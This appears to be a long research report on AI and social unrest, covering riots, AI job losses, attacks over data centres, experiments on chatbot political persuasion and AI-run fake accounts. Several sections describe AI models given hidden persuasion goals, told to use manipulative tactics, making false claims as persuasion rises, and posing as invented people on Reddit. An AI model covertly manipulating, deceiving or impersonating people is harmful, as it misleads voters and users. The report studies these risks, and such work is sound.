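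It also needs somebody to establish the facts in time. On the evening of the murders, no fact-checker could have known who the killer was. The police rejected the name the next day, which left platforms only a few hours before the first riot. A permanent rule against lawful but false posts would also give companies or officials a lot of power over political argument. Parliament had removed wider duties on lawful content for adults from the bill before passing it.

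Platforms could take the narrower step of keeping the names of supposed suspects out of trend lists and search suggestions until the police or a court had confirmed them. This would not require platforms to decide what is true, and users could still post the names. TikTok removed the false name on the evening it appeared, which suggests that this step is practical.

Ofcom announced in December 2024 that it would consult on protocols for emergencies like the riots. In May 2026, MPs were still calling for changes to the online safety rules, and the government was resisting those changes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

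## Machine-breaking in 1830 and job loss from AI today

False claims helped set off the English riots of 2024, but people can also riot over something true. In 1830, farm labourers in southern England smashed threshing machines that worked as intended but were taking their winter work. AI could also lead to unrest by taking jobs. So far, though, the evidence that it is doing so is mixed, and the people behind the best-documented attacks on AI's supporters and developers seem to have had other motives.

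### The Captain Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers did it by hand with a flail and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. The machines cut months of work to weeks, according to a summary of the research quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019).

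The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and took their name from "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

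Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine" to find out where the machines were. They found 549 advertisements, some for farms that came with a machine and others from manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys, then compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes.

Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one, so nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riots. The percentages imply that about nine in ten of the parishes with riots had no recorded machine, though this is partly because the records missed so many machines.

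### What the soil shows

The difference in riot rates could be misleading. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying machines, which would make the machines look less provocative than they were. Or harsh employers may have bought more machines and also angered their workers in other ways.

Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that influenced where machines went but had no other connection with riots, and chose soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on heavy English clay. Parishes with heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as those with light soil. The two kinds of parish were similar in population density, poor relief and earlier unrest.

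The calculation divides one difference by another. Compared with a parish with no heavy soil, one with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots, after adjusting for other characteristics:

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine.

That is far more than the 0.35 to 0.39 riots per machine in a direct comparison of parishes, and it's hard to believe if taken literally. Much of the gap probably comes from missing records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. If the records were equally incomplete everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and each real machine added about 0.7 riots. That is still a large effect, since the average parish had 0.3 riots.

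The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. The harvest of 1830 was poor, and it may have hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others, whether or not they used machines. Machines had been spreading quickly since about 1810, but parishes with light soil didn't become more riotous than the rest until 1830. The machines help explain where people rioted, but bad weather, the harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium probably explain why they rioted that year.

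The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half, probably because people who lost their threshing work could move to the town for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because they couldn't use the soil method on these smaller groups.

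### From a machine to a riot

The history suggests four steps between a new machine and a riot:

1. **Displacement.** People lose work or income. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, while summer unemployment was no different.
2. **Few alternatives.** They can't easily find other work or live on something else.
3. **A visible target.** They can see what is taking their work and reach it. A threshing machine stood in a local barn.
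4. **The ability to organise.** Enough people share the grievance and can act together. Densely populated parishes had more riots, and so did those near the village where the riots began.

For AI, the first two steps hold only in part, and mainly for young people. The third and fourth hold for people who object to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, but most of those people are not the ones losing work.

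### Young workers and AI

Three studies from 2026 compare young people's work in jobs that AI could do with their work in other jobs:

| Country and ages | Measure | More exposed to AI | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 22–25 | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | down 11% | up 10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | down 28% | down 8% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

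The American figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. On an index starting at 100, young workers' employment in the exposed jobs fell to 89, which is 19% below the 110 it would have reached if it had grown as it did in other jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The losses are in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or growing where they use it to help with the work.

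Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a pattern and haven't shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT. An earlier version reported a 16% decline, and Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that its diagnosis was flawed.

The French study, by the Banque de France and a research centre at the business school HEC, found a similar pattern in hiring. Permanent hires of developers and computer engineers in their twenties fell by 42%, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. But companies that used AI heavily had no significant fall in total employment compared with other firms. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026)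 reports that the researchers couldn't establish a cause either, because they measured companies' AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, found that youth hiring fell more in the jobs that AI affects least. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed to American tariffs, immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The Canadian age group starts at 15, so it includes many teenagers in shops and restaurants, and a slump there could hide a modest effect of AI elsewhere. The data showed no collapse in hiring for jobs exposed to AI, though one would probably have been visible even with those teenagers included.

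None of the three studies found general job losses. AI may well be making it harder for young people to start in some office jobs, but even that effect is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether these young people have alternatives. In the US, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in jobs less exposed to AI, so there was other work, though perhaps not what they had trained for. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study found that a shortage of openings raised unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds by 2.9 percentage points between April 2023 and late 2025. The shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills added 1.1 points, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. AI's effect was therefore smaller, but it came when other jobs were also hard to find.

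In both the American and French data, the change comes mainly from reduced hiring, and companies are not dismissing more people. This makes organised protest less likely. A dismissed crane driver at a port knows dozens of others in the same position, but a graduate whose application gets no answer doesn't know who else would have got a job, or whether AI had anything to do with it.

### Votes against data centres

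Data centres are easier to picket than software because they are large buildings at fixed addresses. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten US states, according to a tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

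The measures included bans, temporary halts, limits on energy use and requirements for public approval. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that more than three-quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard supported outright bans. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), a Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The article also cites an August poll in which 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities.

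Campaigners and voters talked mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so lost jobs don't seem to be the main complaint. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined two things that people may dislike for different reasons. A Wisconsin poll before the election found strong opposition to data centres, yet voters there ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

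In a 2025 survey, 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk, according to the French Treasury's paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). If layoffs became common, people who had lost work could join a campaign that already has local organisers and a record of winning.

People are entitled to decide what gets built near their homes, so these votes are not a harm that anyone should try to prevent, even though they may delay useful projects or push them into other states. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Hardly any farm labourers could vote in 1830, so they had no comparable way to stop a machine.

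Treating local opposition to data centres as a threat could make violence more likely. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, cites reports that American law enforcement has begun monitoring it as a possible national security threat. Abrams recommends that the authorities look narrowly for signs of violent intent and that politicians respond to the complaints themselves. That seems right, because someone who expects the police to watch them for attending a planning meeting has less reason to go to one.

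### Attacks on people and property

On 6 April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. Police had not announced an arrest by late October.

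On 10 April a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside the company's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. He has pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder. In July a judge set a date for the next stage of the case, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

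Neither attack was clearly about job loss. The note in Indianapolis was about a building project. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that the document police say they found on the Texan warned that AI would lead to human extinction. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, two groups that campaign against what they see as reckless AI development, condemned the violence, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*.

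The think tank CSIS studied both attacks in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026). It counts them as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign, and neither attack killed anyone, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that one person can attack without most of the four steps, since a lone attacker doesn't need to have lost a job or to be part of a crowd.

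### Why most automation brings no revolt

Caprettini and Voth call unrest over technological unemployment a rare event. They give some reasons why telephone operators and secretaries lost work to machines without an uprising. Recent changes have been fairly gradual and have affected a small part of the workforce at a time, and new technology has often created skilled jobs. Threshing, by contrast, was the main winter work across much of the countryside, and women and boys, whose labour was cheaper, often worked the machines.

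AI may replace some workers while making others so productive that companies want to hire more of them, and DG Trésor concludes that existing studies can't determine the overall effect. The 1830 riots came 44 years after the threshing machine was invented, and companies can adopt software much faster than farmers could buy machinery. A long history without unrest is less reassuring if AI changes work faster and in more occupations at once.

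The gains can also be shared, but they may not cover the workers' losses unless those workers find other jobs. Suppose a farmer spends £100 each winter on threshing wages, and a machine does the same job for £40. The farmer gains £60 and the labourers lose £100. If they find no other work, the farmer could give them the whole gain and they would still be £40 worse off. If they earn £50 elsewhere, the farmer could make up the rest of their loss and keep £10.

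### Income, retraining, bargaining and pace

The usual remedies belong to labour law, welfare and tax policy, not to technical rules about AI. Software that does a junior accountant's work well would pass a safety test, just as a threshing machine would have.

Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, because they let a society become more productive without leaving some people much worse off. England already had poor relief in 1830, but it was under strain, so a welfare system isn't enough if the payments are too small or reach the wrong people. Unemployment insurance today usually depends on having had a job, so if AI mainly reduces hiring, many of the people who lose out won't qualify. Support for first-time jobseekers or subsidies for trainee posts would reach them better.

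Retraining gives workers alternatives only if employers have vacancies. The St. Louis study suggests that the shortage of openings has hurt young Americans more than the demand for new skills has, so retraining alone may help less than hoped.

Collective bargaining gives workers a say before employers install new machines. A union at the port could negotiate advance notice, retraining and a share of the savings from automated cranes. This is probably the remedy most likely to prevent a blockade, but unions mainly represent people who already have jobs.

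Slowing the change can prevent layoffs. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, 8% of whom leave each year, and AI means it needs only 600. If it makes the cut within a year, 80 clerks leave anyway and it has to dismiss the other 320. If it stops replacing those who leave, it reaches 600 in about six years without dismissing anyone. But it hires no clerks in that time, which makes it harder for young people to find a first job.

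## Experiments on how far chatbots change political opinions

AI can also affect politics by changing what voters think. In experiments, talking to a chatbot for about ten minutes typically moves people's opinion of a policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, though most of that change fades within months. It is much less certain how many voters would talk to one for that long if nobody paid them.

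### The largest trials

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models, from small ones that run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were then among the most capable. Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, discussed one of 707 political positions with one of these models. The study involved 42,357 people, but its headline total is 76,977 participants because some people were counted more than once.

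Each participant first answered three questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for the position over two to ten exchanges, and the participant answered the same questions again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, which matters because people may change their answers just from being asked twice.

The effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers at the end. If people who talked to a chatbot average 60 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 10 points. Everybody could have moved a little or a few people could have moved a lot, so the effect isn't the share of people who changed sides.

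Across versions, the chatbots shifted opinions by 9.4 points on average. Conversations with GPT-4.5 shifted them by about 10.5 points, while reading a 200-word message it had written shifted them by 6.9, about two-thirds as much. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

By contrast, an earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British trials were much larger, so they could detect a difference of 3 or 4 points that a smaller study might miss.

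### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user. These are the average gains:

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, on openly available models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
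| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The first row compares versions from August 2024 and March 2025, which OpenAI trained differently after the initial, most expensive stage. Outsiders don't know what the company changed or whether it meant to make the model more persuasive.

The second row covers deliberate training for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the trained model chose the one it scored highest. In the preprint, they report that this raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful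 conversations made no significant difference.

Personalisation had the least effect, although fears about political chatbots often centre on personal data. The researchers gave models the user's opinion and reasons, and also trained them on details such as age, education and party, but no version added more than a point. Half a point could still decide a close vote, but a campaign would gain more from a better prompt than from personal data on every voter.

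The most persuasive prompt told the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence. It beat prompts to tell stories, to appeal to the user's moral values, and to listen at length to the user's views before trying to change them. The last two did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the versions the researchers tested. The researchers assigned the prompts at random but not the number of claims, so something else the prompts changed could account for part of this relationship.

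### More persuasive, less accurate

The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made a chatbot more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version.

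Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. Such a chatbot made 22.5 checkable claims in a conversation of a few minutes, and 30% of them, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. It seems more likely that the falsehoods appear because a model told to produce 25 supporting facts runs out of good ones. If so, a campaign could mislead large numbers of people without asking its chatbot to lie.

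### Trials with candidates

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to change than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change opinions about presidential candidates. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. The model had instructions to stay polite and factual, and to adapt its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

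*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100 after three rounds of messages. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots mostly reduced opposition to the candidate and did little to strengthen existing support.

Press accounts put the larger shift at almost 4 points but disagree about which voters shifted that much. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that it was Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot, while Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that it was Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris one. Science News adds that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

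In Canada, more than 1,500 voters talked to a chatbot that supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in the week before the April 2025 election. In Poland, more than 2,100 people talked to one that supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in the two weeks before the presidential election in May. The effect in each country was about three times as large as in the United States, according to Science in Poland. In Massachusetts, chats about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by more than 10 points. Voters probably change their minds more easily when they know less to begin with, and most Americans already knew a lot about Trump.

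When Lin and colleagues barred the Canadian chatbots from citing facts and data, the chatbots' effect fell by more than half. Most of the claims were accurate, but across countries and models, chatbots that backed right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that backed left-leaning ones. David Rand, who worked on both studies, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out. For example, a chatbot could list six true successes of a government and none of its failures, and the list would still pass a fact-check.

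### Comparison with advertising and human persuaders

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point, and Science in Poland reports that the chatbot effect in the United States was roughly four times that of adverts from 2016 and 2020. These comparisons are loose because the advert figures come from other experiments, with different people and settings.

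Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign advert. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others talked to one of four chatbots that argued for the same policy. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised that share by 20.3. Anthropic's Claude had the largest effect of the four and xAI's Grok the smallest, though Grok's effect was still larger than the video's.

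These numbers are based on how many people came to support the policy, so they aren't comparable with the British effects in points. The chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, which takes considerably longer to read than the video takes to watch, so the study doesn't show that they persuade more per minute. It does cast doubt on the British trials' finding about the fact-heavy prompt. In this study, the same prompt made little difference overall, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

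Human persuaders can also hold a conversation, so they are a fairer comparison for chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with several kinds of human persuaders. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

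Speed and length explain most of this advantage. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

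In a separate trial, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. So the effect extends beyond survey answers to real donations, though a pound is a very small stake.

The most reassuring result came in September 2026, when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the change in opinion last or increase it.

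### Manipulative means and changed outcomes

A shift in opinion alone doesn't show manipulation, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured a chatbot's methods separately from their effects. The nine studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on the topics of public policy, investments and health supplements.

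Researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, under two sets of instructions. One set told it to use manipulative tactics. The other left this out and told it not to deceive people or invent information. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of using a chatbot.

The researchers assessed the means by counting the model's replies that contained at least one of eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. An AI judge counted these replies, in the policy conversations only. The researchers assessed the outcomes by measuring whether people's beliefs moved towards the model's goal and whether people then acted, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of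 their bonus.

The model used the manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. Yet on public policy the two versions changed about as many beliefs, and both changed more than the cards did. Results differed on other topics. The manipulative instructions strengthened more people's existing beliefs about investments, and on health the version without those instructions strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did.

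Results for individual tactics were also mixed. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind, and disparaging other groups with larger ones. These are only correlations, since the model may, for instance, have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm even when it fails, because it is an attempt to get round a person's judgement. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques, by contrast, depends on significant harm. Testing for manipulative tactics also has a practical advantage, because a company can count them before it releases a model.

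But none of the eight tactics counted covers false or selective facts, so a chatbot that made seven false claims in a calm, friendly conversation could score zero. The count also leaves out the hidden goal itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of how to expose such goals to users, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that the AI hides from them. By that definition, both versions of Gemini were manipulative from the first message.

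### From one conversation to an electorate

An effect on one person says little about a country until it is multiplied by the number of people who have the conversation. A simple formula for the total is

population effect = N × s × d × r,

where N is the number of people a campaign reaches, s is the share of them who engage in a full conversation, d is the average effect per conversation in points, and r is the share of the effect that lasts until polling day. Dividing the total by the number of voters gives the average shift across the electorate.

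Here are two cases for a country with 40 million voters. The first two rows are invented, and the next two are close to results from the British trials.

| | Realistic case | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| People reached (N) | 10 million | 30 million |
| Share who engage (s) | 1% | 50% |
| Effect per conversation (d) | 10 points | 16 points |
| Share that lasts a month (r) | 40% | 40% |
| Average shift across all voters | 0.01 points | 2.4 points |

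The extreme result is 240 times the realistic one. The larger share of people who engage accounts for a factor of 50, the greater reach for a factor of 3, and the more persuasive chatbot for a factor of 1.6. Whether chatbots can sway an election therefore depends much more on how many people talk to them than on how persuasive they are.

The estimate also depends on the topic. In the American candidate results, each conversation shifted opinions by about 3 points, and a third of that shift lasted. With those figures, even the extreme case gives a shift of only about 0.4 points. The formula also leaves out competing chatbots. If a rival party's chatbot talked to the same people and was equally persuasive, the two effects would largely cancel out.

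### Would voters talk to a campaign's chatbot?

The main objection to all these trials is that the researchers paid people to take part, while voters can close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) call this a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are probably also the hardest to get people to have. Participants in Lin's study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but a voter who recognised a party's chatbot might never start a conversation with it.

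Participants in the British trials could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. This suggests they found the conversations interesting, but they had already signed up for a study and set aside the time.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) treats persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Using simulations that include the cost of getting people's attention, it estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign with $1 million could thus persuade about 13,500 to 20,800 people with chatbots and 10,000 without them. The paper concluded that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, but it predicted that the risk would grow as more people used them. The estimate predates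 newer models, which may persuade more people for the same money.

The strongest reply is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to a chatbot every week, some of them about politics, so nobody needs to lure voters to a new one. A company that tilted its own assistant, or an intruder who gained control of it, would already have an audience. This would bring the share who engage much closer to the extreme case. Still, people mostly want help with something else, so they would notice an assistant that kept returning to politics. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a report of a recent trial, suggests that a tilt would lose some of its effect if users noticed it. A slight tilt in answers to political questions that users raised themselves would be harder to notice.

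### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots' ability to change minds by supplying many relevant facts is also useful for correcting false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used conversations with AI to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and followed the effect for two months. The trial on perceived bias had ChatGPT correct common misconceptions about economics, with instructions not to fabricate evidence or deceive anyone. A chatbot may do this better than a general fact-check because it can answer a reader's specific doubts immediately.

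But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a model corrects or misleads people depends on what its operator asks for and how accurate it is. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 trials, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A law that only limited how persuasive a chatbot could be would therefore make chatbots less effective at correcting false beliefs as well as at spreading them.

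### Deception, hidden sponsors and training

A rule against deception could require chatbots that campaign for someone to meet an accuracy standard. Regulators could test compliance by running sample conversations and checking the claims. The rule would leave voters better informed, but it probably wouldn't make the chatbots much less persuasive, because accurate and inaccurate claims appear to persuade people about equally well. It also wouldn't catch misleading omissions.

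Hidden sponsorship is easier to define. A rule could make a chatbot disclose that it is an AI, who is paying for it and what it is meant to make the user believe. Researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, and Lin's participants changed their minds even though they knew the chatbot's purpose. So disclosure shouldn't count as protection against persuasion, but it lets people decline the conversation or look for the other side's case. The rule wouldn't stop operators who ignore it, such as those who run fake accounts.

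The third target is training for persuasion. Vargiu and Nai argue that regulation should cover how companies train and optimise their models as well as what the models say, and suggest that companies be transparent about the aims of that training. The GPT-4o result is a reason to ask for test results too, since a routine update can raise persuasiveness more than deliberate training does. A company could measure persuasiveness before each release, much as Google DeepMind counted manipulative tactics.

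Large companies could comply with such a rule, but it would be harder to enforce on small models, which anyone can download and train in private. Kobi Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that developers can tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge commercial ones. They would still need thousands of conversations with records of how much each person's mind changed, and these are much scarcer than the models. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the British trials, doesn't let its researchers share such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

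## Fake accounts run by AI

Voters who mistake an AI for another person can't choose to avoid it, as they could with a campaign's chatbot. Fake accounts therefore avoid the main obstacle in the chatbot experiments, which was getting people to start a conversation. Several fake accounts together can also make a rare opinion look common. Most of the AI-run influence campaigns that companies have exposed so far reached few real people, though exposed campaigns may not be typical.

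### How fake accounts create false agreement

Unlike an openly political chatbot, fake accounts hide who is speaking and how many people really hold a view. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. The operators then used ChatGPT to write a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash, at least some of which consisted of their own comments.

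Faking a majority takes surprisingly few accounts in a small group. If 30 people are discussing a wind farm and 10 of them support it, 11 fake supporters turn that minority into a majority of 21 to 20. In general, if a share p of n real people hold a view, and p is less than half, an operator needs more than

n × (1 − 2p)

fake accounts to make it look like the majority view. With the same one-third support among 3 million people, that means more than a million accounts. But nobody reads 3 million opinions. A reader who sees only the top 30 comments under a news story is in much the same position as the small group.

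*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people find a claim more believable after seeing it several times. Older campaigns often repeated one message word for word, which software can easily spot. AI can reword the message each time, which makes the repetition harder to detect.

Running fake accounts with AI saves a lot of labour. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model can write that many short posts in an hour or so. It can also answer strangers within seconds and keep hundreds of invented personalities consistent, which used to take a large staff.

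### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues examined 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September its operators mostly copied stories from a few highly partisan sites. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change partly because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one about an article's cynical tone towards NATO.

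After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. It also covered a wider range of topics and published more about guns and crime.

To see whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible.

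This is good evidence that AI let a real propaganda site publish more without becoming less convincing. But Wack and colleagues compared only one site before and after the change, so they can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. They also measured persuasion among people paid to read the articles, not how many people normally read them. Tens of thousands of people on social media repeated the operation's best-known success, a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper when it published such stories.

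### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. Their write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of AI comment with those of ordinary users:

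| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details guessed from the user's past posts | 18% |
| AI without personal details | 17% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The human figure is easy to beat because it includes hasty replies. But the write-up also ranks the best AI version above 99% of the forum's regular commenters, which is stronger evidence.

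The exact numbers are also open to doubt for other reasons. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but left out 583 of them that were later missing from the forum. If people tended to delete posts after discussions that went badly, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The Decoder reported 137 deltas from 1,783 comments (just under 8%). The two rates aren't directly comparable, since the AI often commented more than once on a post, but the rate clearly depends on what is counted.

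Some of the accounts also lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Readers may have responded to these invented experiences more than to the arguments.

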